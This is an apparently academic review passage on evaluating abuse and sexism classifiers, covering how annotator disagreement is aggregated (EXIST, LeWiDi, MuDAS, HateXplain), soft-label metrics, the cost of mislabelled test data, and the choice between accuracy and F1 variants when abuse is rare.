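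For each tweet in its 2023 dataset, EXIST kept both a single label and the full set of votes. Six crowd workers of different ages and genders labelled each tweet (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of EXIST 2023*). On the yes-or-no question, the single label, which the organisers call "hard", is the answer that at least four of the six workers chose. The organisers remove three-three ties from the hard evaluation.

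| | Tweets | Sexist | Not sexist | Tied and removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6,920 | 2,697 | 3,367 | 856 (12%) |
| Development | 1,038 | 455 | 479 | 104 (10%) |
| Test | 2,076 | 827 | 980 | 269 (13%) |

Of the test tweets that keep a label, 46% are sexist. The figure would be 53% if the organisers had counted ties as sexist, and 40% if they had counted them as not sexist. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, instead settled ties at random, which keeps every post but gives some of them arbitrary labels.

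EXIST's thresholds are lower for its finer questions, presumably because votes spread over more options. The 2025 rules require more than two votes for the author's intention and more than one for a category of sexism. In 2025, Plaza and colleagues had pairs of students, one man and one woman, label TikTok videos, and EXIST 2026 requires more than one vote for a video's label. With two judgements per video, this rule drops every video on which the pair disagrees.

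### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the share of annotators who chose each option. In the constructed set, a post that two of three annotators marked as abusive has the soft label 0.67 abusive and 0.33 not abusive. A system is then scored on how closely it predicts those shares. In EXIST 2026, 40% of the sets of predictions used soft labels.

With soft labels, a system can learn which posts people disagree about, but three annotators give only a crude measure of that disagreement. If 30% of potential readers would call a post abusive, a panel of three will cast no votes for "abusive" 34% of the time, one vote 44%, and two or three votes 22%. Some of the recorded disagreement is also inconsistency, since Evkoski and colleagues' annotators changed 12% of their own labels on a second reading. Soft labels are therefore better justified with six or more judgements per post than with three.

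### Measuring the distance between two sets of votes

Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted share and the actual share for every label. For the post with two votes of three, a system that gives a 0.90 probability of abuse scores

|0.90 − 0.67| + |0.10 − 0.33| = 0.47

A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. The score for a test set is the average over its posts. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses this average alongside a soft Brier score, which squares each gap before adding. Some papers, such as *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers tweets with unstated arguments, count only the gap for the positive label. This halves the score when there are two labels.

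Cross-entropy, the older measure, multiplies each actual share by the negative logarithm of the predicted share and adds up the products. The table compares the three measures on the same post.

| Predicted probability of abuse | Manhattan distance | Soft Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 (exactly right) | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
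| 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 1.54 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.22 | infinite |

The 2023 edition of Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of shared tasks for systems that model disagreement, used cross-entropy as its main measure on datasets covering hate speech, misogyny, offensive tweets and abuse of chatbots. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues dropped cross-entropy for the next edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), because Rizzi and colleagues (2024) had shown that it behaves counterintuitively and that Manhattan distance suits yes-or-no labels better.

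In the table, a perfect prediction doesn't score zero because the annotators' votes are split. On a post that all annotators flagged, a system that gives only a 0.60 probability of abuse scores 0.51, which is better than the perfect prediction above. In the EXIST 2025 results for tweets, even the annotators' own vote shares have a cross-entropy of 0.55. The table also shows that a single overconfident prediction can outweigh hundreds of good ones, since the penalty has no upper limit.

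Manhattan distance ignores the order of labels, so the 2025 task scored predictions on rating scales by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move to match the real ones. Suppose annotators can answer "yes", "unsure" or "no", and all of them answer "yes". Predicting all "unsure" and predicting all "no" both give a Manhattan distance of 2, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 for "unsure" and 2 for "no".

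Manhattan distance can also favour a system that never predicts abuse. In the constructed set, a system that gives every post a zero probability of abuse has an average distance of 0.18. One that gives every post 0.09, the true share of abusive judgements, does worse at 0.31, though neither system distinguishes between posts. The soft Brier score reverses the ranking, with 0.13 for the first system and 0.11 for the second. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) calls it a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a system can expect its best score only by reporting its actual probability estimates. For a corpus with little abuse, a paper should report the soft Brier score beside the Manhattan distance, along with the score of a system that always predicts zero.

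*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure* reports several measures, since rankings can change with the measure chosen. Besides Manhattan distance, it includes a rank correlation that tests whether the model is unsure about the same posts that divided the annotators, and a calibration measure that tests whether posts scored 0.6 get about three votes out of five.

### EXIST's soft score

EXIST uses the Information Contrast Measure (ICM) for hard labels and a version called ICM-Soft for soft ones. Both treat a label as worth more if it is rare. For soft labels, the worth of a vote share is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a post reaches at least that share. If a quarter of the tweets have at least five "sexist" votes out of six, five votes are worth 2 bits. If half have at least three, three votes are worth 1 bit. (The organisers estimate these probabilities from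 a normal curve fitted to the votes.) The score for a post is then

2 × worth of the prediction + 2 × worth of the votes − 3 × worth of the two combined

where combining takes the larger share for each label. Counting the "sexist" label alone, a system that correctly predicts five votes scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 bits. One that predicts three scores 2 + 4 − 6 = 0.

The measure can also take account of subcategories, so that confusing a sexist tweet with a harmless one is penalised more than confusing two kinds of sexism. It is hard to interpret, so the organisers also publish a normalised version, in which the annotators' own vote shares score 1. In 2023 they set 0 at the score of a system that always predicts the rarest class, and in 2025 at the score of one that predicts nothing, so the normalised scores of those two years are on different scales.

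A system can also score higher on ICM-Soft by using the number of annotators. With six annotators, the share of "sexist" votes can take only seven values. In *When Multiple Perspectives and an Optimization Process Lead to Better Performance*, Erbani, Egyed-Zsigmond and colleagues (2023) moved each of their model's predictions to the nearest possible value. This adjustment, which added no information about sexism, raised ICM-Soft from 1.01 to 1.15 on the yes-or-no question for English tweets, while cross-entropy stayed at 0.52.

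### Predicting each annotator separately

A soft label of 0.5 doesn't show whether six annotators were guessing or two groups of three completely disagreed. In one of the 2023 LeWiDi datasets, three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three people from a control group labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Whenever the labels split exactly along group lines, the Muslim annotators had labelled the tweet as hate speech and the control group had not.

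A panel with two annotators from the control group and one Muslim annotator would have labelled all those tweets "not hateful". Dawid and Skene's method would not help, because it has to treat one group's votes on each tweet as mistakes.

Systems can instead predict how each annotator would label a post. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe a model by Davani and colleagues that has a separate output for each annotator, with no significant loss of accuracy. LeWiDi made this a separate task in 2025. For unordered labels, it scored systems by the share of individual judgements they got wrong. That year's four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference, so the results may not carry over to abuse.

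On the irony data, where 506 people had each labelled some of the posts, the winner got 28.9% of judgements wrong, against 31.6% for always predicting the most frequent label. No other team was significantly better than that baseline. The inference data came from only four annotators, and there the best system got 12.4% wrong, against 34.5% for the baseline. The system probably did well partly because it could read the explanations these annotators had written for their labels. In both datasets, every annotator in the test set had also appeared in training, so the task did not test whether a system can predict a new annotator's judgements.

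Predicting individuals still seems worthwhile, because the three top-ranked teams built their soft labels from such predictions.

### Which reference suits which purpose

A moderator has to either keep a post or remove it, so a system that does the moderator's job needs a test with one right answer per post. A majority vote or an expert can supply that answer if the guidelines were prescriptive. With soft labels, someone still has to choose the share of votes at which a post is removed.

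The argument against a single label is strongest when annotators disagree along group lines, as they did with the Brexit tweets. A majority vote then favours the larger group on the panel, which, for posts about a minority, is rarely the group under attack. If a corpus records only the winning label, its users cannot tell that this has happened.

These arguments concern different uses, so the choice should follow from what the test is for:

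| Purpose | Suitable reference |
|---|---|
| Enforcing a written policy | Majority vote, with an expert for contested posts |
| Cleaning up labels from many crowd workers of uneven care | Dawid and Skene, if each worker labelled enough posts |
| Finding posts for a human to review, where a miss is costly | Any vote, with a small fixed panel |
| Removing posts or suspending users automatically | Unanimity, since a wrong accusation is costly |
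| Estimating how readers will react | Soft labels from a large and varied panel |
| Checking whether a system sides with one group | Each annotator's own labels |

Different questions about the same corpus can need different kinds of reference. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) tested language models on 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a German state election. For questions with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.667, such as whether a post was political, they scored the models against the majority vote using F1. For the others, including whether a post was intolerant (alpha 0.48), they compared the models' answers with the spread of human votes.

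The models ranked differently on the soft scores. The largest Qwen model had the best F1 on both high-agreement questions, but the medium-sized one had a better soft Brier score on intolerance (0.12 against 0.20, where lower is better). Matching the type of reference label to the question makes sense, but alpha is a poor basis for the choice because it falls when a label is rare. A question with a clear rule about a rare kind of abuse could be given soft labels only because few posts break the rule. A better basis is whether the guidelines asked annotators for their opinions or asked them to apply a rule.

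Dataset builders should release the individual labels, whichever kind of reference label they choose. Prabhakaran and colleagues want dataset users to decide for themselves whether and how to combine those labels. The number of votes for each label on each post is enough to apply any of the counting rules and calculate soft labels, but estimating reliability or comparing groups also requires knowing which annotator or group cast each vote.

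## How disagreement among annotators affects a system's score

Some reference labels will be wrong, whichever rule produces them. A system loses marks whenever it correctly classifies a post with a wrong label, so even a system that made no mistakes would not get a perfect score.

### What wrong labels cost a perfect system

Suppose that 80 of the 1,000 posts in a test set are truly abusive, under a definition clear enough to settle every case. The annotators miss 8 of these and wrongly mark 9 harmless posts as abusive, so 81 posts carry the abusive label. A system that judges every post correctly then gets this confusion matrix:

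| | System flags the post | System passes the post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: abusive | 72 | 9 | 81 |
| Reference label: not abusive | 8 | 911 | 919 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

accuracy = (72 + 911) / 1,000 = 0.983

positive-class F1 = 2 × 72 / (2 × 72 + 8 + 9) = 0.894

The 17 wrong labels cost 0.017 in accuracy but 0.106 in F1, because F1 sets them against only 72 true positives.

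The loss grows as abuse gets rarer. In the next table, only the prevalence of abuse changes. The annotators always miss 10% of abusive posts and wrongly mark about 1% of harmless ones as abusive.

| Truly abusive posts | Accuracy of a perfect system | Positive-class F1 of a perfect system | Abusive labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.945 | 0.94 | 1% |
| 24% | 0.969 | 0.93 | 3% |
| 8% | 0.983 | 0.89 | 11% |
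| 1% | 0.989 | 0.63 | 52% |

F1 declines because 1% of the harmless posts are wrongly labelled abusive. When the harmless class is large, these mistakes can outnumber all the real abuse, and in the last row they make up more than half of the abusive labels. Missed abusive posts alone would leave F1 at 0.95 in every row, because their number shrinks along with the abusive class. Accuracy rises as F1 falls, so a paper that reports only accuracy would hide the problem.

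The constructed test set from the earlier sections gives a similar figure. Dawid and Skene's method estimated that the majority vote misses about 13 or 14 abusive posts in that set and wrongly marks about one harmless post as abusive. If those estimates are right, a perfect system scored against the majority vote would get an F1 of about 0.91.

### Random errors and shared biases

For an imperfect system, it also matters which posts have the wrong labels. Suppose the constructed system catches 48 of the 80 truly abusive posts and wrongly flags 48 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.545. The next table shows its score for two ways of placing the same 17 errors in the reference labels.

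| Reference labels | Constructed system | Perfect system |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.545 | 1.00 |
| 17 wrong, on random posts of each class | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| 17 wrong, all on posts that the system also gets wrong | 0.64 | 0.89 |

Random annotation errors lower both systems' scores, but they lower the better system's score more, so the measured gap between the two is smaller than the true one. If the weaker system makes the same mistakes as the annotators, its score is too high. A system that made exactly the annotators' 17 mistakes and no others would score 1.00, higher than a system that made no mistakes.

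A system can easily learn its annotators' mistakes if the same people label the training and test posts. Suppose those people tend to read African American English as offensive, as the conservative workers in the study by Sap and colleagues did. A system trained on their labels will learn to flag the dialect, and those flags will count as correct because the test labels have the same bias. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, make the general point that machine learning can tolerate unreliable labels as long as the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement has a pattern, the system learns the pattern along with the task, and its score looks better than it should.

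An agreement coefficient can't distinguish these cases. A better check is to have different people label some of the test posts using the same guidelines. If the system scores much lower against their labels, it has probably learned habits of the original annotators.

### Scores on agreed and contested posts

Nobody knows the true labels of a real corpus, but researchers can compare a system's scores on posts where annotators agreed and posts where they didn't. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for the systems of that time in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Five MTurk workers labelled each of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. They were unanimous on 43% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and split three to two on 28%. The share of close splits is high because the researchers deliberately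 oversampled tweets on which a group of classifiers disagreed.

They then fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on 1,800 tweets with at least four matching votes and tested it separately on each level of agreement, with equal numbers of offensive and harmless tweets. They also had crowd workers relabel 1,173 English test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a shared task in which most teams had scored above 0.90, and then recalculated the scores of 81 submissions.

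| Votes for the winning label | F1 of BERT, balanced tweets | Average F1 of 81 submissions, OffensEval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.574 | 0.656 |

Guessing would score about 0.5 on the balanced tweets, so BERT was barely better than guessing on the tweets with the closest annotator votes. But the labels on those tweets were not random. A model trained only on 900 tweets with three-to-two votes had an F1 of 0.639 over all the test tweets, compared with 0.505 for one trained on the same tweets with coin-flip labels.

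Annotators agreed unanimously on 76% of the tweets in the OffensEval sample and split three to two on fewer than 10%, which Leonardelli and colleagues consider the most likely reason for the high scores. They estimated a similar mix (69% and 12%) in the 400,000 tweets they had started from, so close splits may be uncommon on Twitter overall. But F1 depends mainly on the offensive tweets, where the difference was larger. Among tweets with an offensive majority, 20% were split three to two in the OffensEval sample, compared with an estimated 39% in the 400,000. OffensEval's offensive tweets were therefore clearer than ordinary ones, and its scores probably overstated the systems' performance.

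More recently, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found the same gap in HateXplain, a corpus of 20,148 posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They fine-tuned BERT on the majority labels and tested it on about 1,900 posts, half of them contested. Accuracy was 0.69 overall, but 0.80 on posts the annotators agreed on and 0.58 on contested ones.

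Two other training methods did not close the accuracy gap between agreed and contested posts. A model trained on soft labels had almost the same two accuracies. A model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators was more accurate on agreed posts (0.83) and less accurate on contested ones (0.55). Its one advantage was lower confidence when it was wrong. On posts where annotators disagreed only about whether the text was hateful or offensive, its average confidence in a wrong answer was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels.

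Such hateful-or-offensive disputes made up 405 of the 950 contested test posts, or 42.6%. Muhumuza and colleagues reasonably see this as a concentration at the boundary between the two labels, but it is a moderate one, since an even spread over the three possible pairs of labels would give each pair a third. In the other 545 contested posts, at least one annotator chose "normal", so the dispute was about whether the post was abusive at all. Merging the two abusive labels would therefore still leave 28% of the test set contested, down from about half.

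The words that HateXplain's annotators highlighted to justify their labels are evidence against careless annotation. When two annotators disagreed on whether a post was offensive or hateful, their highlights overlapped by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 in over half of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that the annotators had read the post but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. The evidence is not conclusive, since a careless reader and a careful one would highlight the same word in a post with one obvious slur.

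### MuDAS: careful annotators who still disagree

The strongest evidence that annotators can still disagree under good quality control comes from MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Bazaid and Zubiaga (*What Majority Labels Hide*, 2026) collected the comments between June and August 2026 from 68 videos on subjects such as marriage, work and women's dress. They chose videos by subject so that sexist and harmless comments would come from the same discussions. They then used a small language model to find comments that were likely to be sexist, and oversampled them. In the final dataset, 42% of comments are labelled sexist by majority vote.

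For each dialect, a group of two men and one woman labelled all the comments. They had to be citizens of the country in question, born there and still living there. Bazaid and Zubiaga introduced this rule after a pilot round in which some participants' labels differed sharply from the rest. The guidelines described eight kinds of sexism, with examples in the dialect, and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist.

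The annotators passed both quality checks. On 450 hidden test comments with clear answers, half of them sexist, they were right 98.3% of the time on average, and the majority label was always right. When 96 comments came up again in a later batch, they gave the same label 93.4% of the time. Yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.53, and 34% of the comments were contested.

These figures imply that any two annotators of a comment disagreed 23% of the time, while an annotator disagreed with their own earlier label less than 7% of the time. Annotators' inconsistency with themselves can therefore explain less than a third of the disagreement, whereas it could explain more than half in the Slovenian study by Evkoski and colleagues. The rest of the disagreement here seems to come from how readily each person calls a comment sexist. Of the three Moroccan annotators, one labelled 33% of comments sexist and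 another 55%. This difference could not show up on the hidden test comments, because they were clear cases and the annotators differed on borderline ones.

Bazaid and Zubiaga then compared GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI language model, with MARBERT and AraBERT, two smaller Arabic models that they fine-tuned on the majority labels. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism and a few labelled examples. On the combined test set of 1,347 comments, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro F1 of 0.799, AraBERT 0.771 and MARBERT 0.759. Four language models built for Arabic did worse. The best of them scored 0.693, slightly below a simple classifier based on word counts (0.702).

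Depending on the test set, GPT-5.6 Terra and the two fine-tuned models misclassified 30% to 45% of the comments that annotators disagreed on and 9% to 23% of those they all agreed on. No model had seen the individual annotators' votes on the test comments, but the share of comments that each model called sexist rose steadily with the number of annotators who had called them sexist.

GPT-5.6 Terra and the fine-tuned models made opposite kinds of mistakes, as the next table shows. The table's ranges cover the three dialects and the combined test set.

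| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, combined test set | 0.799 | 0.759 and 0.771 |
| Number of comments called sexist, compared with the majority vote | 14–49% more | from 9% fewer to 10% more |
| Share of errors that are false positives | 71–86% | 42–58% |
| Unanimously sexist comments missed | 3–11% | 12–26% |
| Typical errors | Flags religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles | Miss sexist generalisations in longer comments and claims about a wife's duties |

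Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 89 false positives that GPT-5.6 Terra produced and both fine-tuned models avoided. The largest group was 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice, such as one telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation and not a choice. All three annotators had called 23 of these 35 not sexist, so not all of the model's errors were on borderline comments. The prompt's wording explains some of the over-flagging. With a gender-neutral definition of sexism, the model produced 238 false positives instead of 206, partly because it also flagged criticism of men. But even 206 is more than three times the 64 comments it missed. A moderator comparing these models by macro F1 alone would not see that one tends to flag religious discussion and the other tends to miss subtler sexism.

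GPT-5.6 Terra's small lead over AraBERT is also uncertain. Bazaid and Zubiaga ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times, because its answers vary, and trained AraBERT three times from different random starting points. When they averaged the scores of the separate runs, the lead was 0.028, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.053. When they first combined each model's three runs into one decision per comment, the lead was 0.023, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.052, which includes zero. A paper that reported only the first calculation could therefore have called the lead significant. The test set also contained 90 of the hidden test comments, which are easier than the rest. Without them, both intervals include zero.

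The models' scores also depended on which annotators Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two annotators who most often used the sexist label on 83% and 85% of comments, and with the third on 73%. It would probably have scored lower against a panel with two annotators like the third.

Contested posts don't explain every low score. Most models did worst on the Egyptian comments, which had the fewest contested cases. To account for differences in agreement between dialects, Bazaid and Zubiaga calculated each model's error rate across all dialects for comments with zero, one, two and three sexist votes, then worked out the score those rates would give on each dialect's test set. For the few-shot GPT-5.6 Terra and the four Arabic language models, the Egyptian score was 0.07 to 0.17 below the average of the other two dialects, and differences in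 agreement accounted for at most 0.03 of that gap. The same calculation would help anyone comparing scores from test sets with different levels of agreement.

The main weakness of MuDAS is that comments from the same video can appear in both training and test data, which may favour the fine-tuned models. Each dialect also has its own group of only three annotators, so a difference between dialects could be a difference between annotators.

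### Why dropping contested posts raises scores

Dropping contested posts is common. Bazaid and Zubiaga's list of Arabic corpora includes one in Algerian dialect that contains only unanimously labeled comments. EXIST's hard evaluation leaves out posts on which annotators tied.

The constructed test set shows the effect. Suppose that the system's 80 errors fall on these posts:

| Votes for "abusive" | Posts | System flags | Errors |
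|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 850 | 28 | 28 |
| 1 of 3 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 of 3 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 of 3 | 40 | 32 | 8 |

The system is wrong on 40% of the 110 contested posts and 4% of the others. Its F1 on all posts is 0.545. Without the contested posts, the same system has 32 true positives, 28 false positives and 8 false negatives, so its F1 is 64 / (64 + 28 + 8) = 0.64.

The increase depends on errors being concentrated where annotators disagree. Dropping contested posts also lowers the share of abusive posts from 8% to 4.5%, which by itself would reduce F1. If the system had caught 60% of abusive posts and wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless ones at every level of agreement, its F1 would have fallen to 0.44. In real data, errors are concentrated enough to have a large effect. Accuracy on HateXplain would rise from 0.69 to 0.80 if the test set contained only posts its annotators agreed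 on.

Ruiz and colleagues also conclude that benchmarks built only on consensus can overstate models' ability at content moderation. Their TikTok study supports this less directly. It separated whole questions rather than individual posts, so its scores can't show how much any model's result would rise without the contested posts.

A moderator can't drop the posts that people disagree about, so the score on all posts better reflects how the system will perform in use. Researchers can easily publish it alongside the score without contested posts and a score for each number of votes. Systems can't yet identify the contested posts themselves. In MuDAS, no model did so reliably, even when trained on the spread of votes.

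### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a system could reach (*Consistency is Key*, 2023), presumably because a system can hardly be expected to match people better than they match one another. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that state this assumption without giving a source. Neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find one.

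Evkoski and colleagues argue that, if one accepts that hate speech is ambiguous, there is very little room to improve their two-class hate speech model. The model matched annotators' labels on 80% of new tweets, and two annotators matched each other on 79%. The alphas were also close, at 0.57 for the model and 0.60 for the annotators. The model had plenty of room to improve on the finer labels. For violent tweets, the agreement between annotators was 0.62 and the model's F1 was 0.26.

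Disagreement among annotators limits how often a system can match their individual judgements, but this limit is higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other. If two annotators call a post abusive and one doesn't, the system contradicts the fewest people by siding with the majority. In the constructed set, a system that always did so would match 96.3% of individual judgements, while any two annotators match on only 92.7%. With three annotators and two labels, this system's disagreement rate is always exactly half that of a pair of annotators.

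The MuDAS figures allow the same comparison for real models. The first two columns below are calculated from the share of contested comments in each test set, and the last two are averages over each dialect's three annotators.

| Test set | Two annotators match | Highest possible match with an annotator | GPT-5.6 Terra matches an annotator | AraBERT matches an annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 77% | 89% | 75% | 74% |
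| Egyptian | 83% | 92% | 72% | 75% |
| Moroccan | 78% | 89% | 80% | 76% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scores above the supposed ceiling on the Moroccan comments and well below it on the Egyptian ones. The highest possible figures are optimistic, because a system could reach them only by predicting every majority label, including those that arose by chance.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to explain how a system can match annotators better than they match each other. They gave each item a random probability of being labelled positive by an annotator. Two simulated annotators both labelled all 100 test items and split the 1,000 training items equally, and a simple model learned from the training labels. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' average F1 against each other was 0.58, and the model's average F1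 against them was 0.67.

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other because it consistently gives the more likely label. If an annotator would call a post abusive 70% of the time, two annotators agree on it with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model that always calls it abusive agrees with each of them with a probability of 0.70. Two annotators disagree when either one alone gives the less likely label, whereas the model disagrees with an annotator only when that annotator gives it.

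Richie and colleagues then made the simulation harder for the model. They gave the two annotators different thresholds, made the annotators more consistent, hid one of the factors behind their judgements from the model, and added noise to its answers. The model still outperformed the annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight that it lost, it lacked information that the annotators had, and in seven of them it was also noisy. Different thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

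These results show that a system's score can exceed annotator agreement, but not that real systems usually do. The simulated model had the right mathematical form and lacked at most one minor factor. Abuse detection systems can lack much more, such as the video that a comment refers to or the meaning of a new slur.

Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems in six papers, mostly on medical text, that scored higher than the agreement between human annotators. This shows that systems can exceed human agreement, but they had searched specifically for such papers, and the measure of agreement varied from one paper to another. For offensive language, *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) reports that language models surpassed individual human annotators on three of five datasets and were competitive on the other two.

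### What a score above human agreement means

When a system scores above human agreement, the two figures may not be comparable. Kappa and F1 are on different scales, so an F1 of 0.70 can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.55. Even when the measure is the same, the system is usually scored against a majority label, while human agreement is measured between individual annotators. Suppose that each annotator is right 90% of the time and that they make mistakes independently. Two annotators then agree on 82% of posts. The majority label of three annotators is right 97% of the time, and a system as accurate as one annotator matches that label on 88% of posts, which is six points above human agreement.

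A fair comparison scores a human and a system on the same task. For each post, the builder sets one annotator aside, takes the majority label of the others as the reference, and scores both that annotator and the system against it. This requires at least four annotators per post, or a rule for ties.

A system that wins that comparison predicts the group's usual judgement better than a typical member does. Whether it is also better at recognising abuse depends on the annotators' mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that the agreement between annotators puts an upper bound on their average accuracy against the true labels. If annotators make independent mistakes and each is right with probability *a*, two of them are both right *a*² of the time. They therefore agree at least that often, so *a* can't exceed the square root of their agreement. If they agree on 81%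 of posts, their average accuracy is at most 90%, and a system shown to be more accurate than that is better than they are. But if the annotators share a bias, a system that has learned it will look superhuman.

Relabelling a test set shows more directly how much room it leaves for systems to improve. In the OffensEval sample, the majority vote of the new crowd workers differed from the official label on 75 of 1,173 tweets, although the instructions were much the same. If both sets of labels mark about the same number of tweets as offensive, the new workers' majority would have a macro F1 of about 0.92 against the official labels. Most submissions scored above 0.90, so ranking the best of them by small differences made little sense.

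EDOS seems to leave more room for improvement. The organisers' rereading suggests that about 39 of the 162 entries that all ten of the top systems got wrong were mislabelled. Those errors alone would lower a perfect system's macro F1 by about 0.01, whereas the winner scored 0.875. The true reduction must be larger, because nobody reread the other 3,838 entries.

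## Choosing a score when abusive posts are rare

Even with correct reference labels, researchers still have to choose a score, and the choice matters most when abuse is rare. Suppose two systems label the constructed test set of 1,000 posts, 80 of them abusive. The constructed system from the first worked example catches 48 abusive posts, misses 32 and wrongly flags 48 harmless ones, so it gets 80 posts wrong. The do-nothing system never flags anything, so it also gets 80 wrong.

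| Score | Do-nothing system | Constructed system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Micro F1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Macro F1 | 0.479 | 0.751 |
| Positive-class F1 | 0 | 0.545 |

### What each F1 averages

The do-nothing system has no true positives, so its positive-class F1 is 0. The harmless class has an F1 as well, which treats "not abusive" as the label to find. For the constructed system it is 2 × 872 / (2 × 872 + 80) = 0.956, and for the do-nothing system it is slightly higher, at 0.958. Macro F1 gives the two classes equal weight, while weighted F1 weights them by size:

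macro F1 = (0.545 + 0.956) / 2 = 0.751

weighted F1 = 0.08 × 0.545 + 0.92 × 0.956 = 0.92

The system that flags nothing scores nearly 0.5 on macro F1 because half of the score comes from the easy, harmless class. Almost any sensible system has a harmless-class F1 of about 0.95 on this set, so raising positive-class F1 by 0.10 adds only about 0.05 to macro F1. Readers can also estimate the F1 for each class from macro F1. If the winner of EDOS flagged about as many entries as were sexist, its macro F1 of 0.875 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.81 on the sexist class and 0.94 on the other.

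Micro F1 pools the counts of both classes before calculating a single F1. Each misclassified post counts twice, as a false negative for its true class and as a false positive for the class the system chose. The 80 errors become 80 false negatives and 80 false positives, so micro F1 is 2 × 920 / (2 × 920 + 80 + 80) = 0.92, the same as accuracy. The two scores are always equal when every post has exactly one label. But some papers use the name differently. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives "micro average F1" as another name for positive-class F1, so a published micro F1 is worth checking against the accuracy.

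There is little reason to use weighted F1 when abusive posts are rare. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, finds no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy and shows that it can rise when a system makes more mistakes. For example, a system that flags nothing in a set of 100 abusive and 100 harmless posts has a weighted F1 of 0.333. If ten harmless posts are added and the system flags them all, its weighted F1 rises to 0.338.

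### The misogyny baselines of Guest and colleagues

Guest and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.43 in their abstract, but the two scores come from different models. They trained a logistic regression on single words, a BERT model, and a BERT model with class weights, which make mistakes on misogynistic entries count for more during training. The test set had 1,277 entries, 103 of them misogynistic. They published the confusion matrix only for the weighted model, but the other models' counts can be calculated from their precision and recall.

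| Model | Misogynistic entries caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Positive-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| BERT | 31 | 15 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| BERT with class weights | 52 | 86 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

The model with the best F1 is less accurate than a system that flags nothing, and the most accurate model misses 72 of the 103 misogynistic entries. The two BERT models have almost the same F1 but would perform very differently in use. With class weights, BERT caught 21 more misogynistic entries but raised 71 more false alarms, so the weights are worth using only if missing a misogynistic entry is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. None of these scores would show that 83 of the weighted model's 86 false alarms were entries that referred to women but fitted none of the codebook's categories.

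### Two formulas called macro F1

Some papers instead calculate macro F1 by averaging precision and recall separately over the classes, then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found both formulas in published work under the same name.

For the constructed system, both formulas give 0.75. They diverge when a system has high precision and low recall on one class, as in this confusion matrix for a very cautious system:

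| | Flags the post | Passes the post | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 8 | 72 | 0.10 |
| Harmless | 0 | 920 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.93 | |

The cautious system's F1 scores on the two classes are 0.18 and 0.96, which average 0.57. The harmonic mean of its mean precision (0.96) and mean recall (0.55) is 0.70. The two formulas can also rank systems differently. A system that catches 24 abusive posts with 56 false alarms scores 0.62 on both, which is higher than the cautious system on the first formula and lower on the second.

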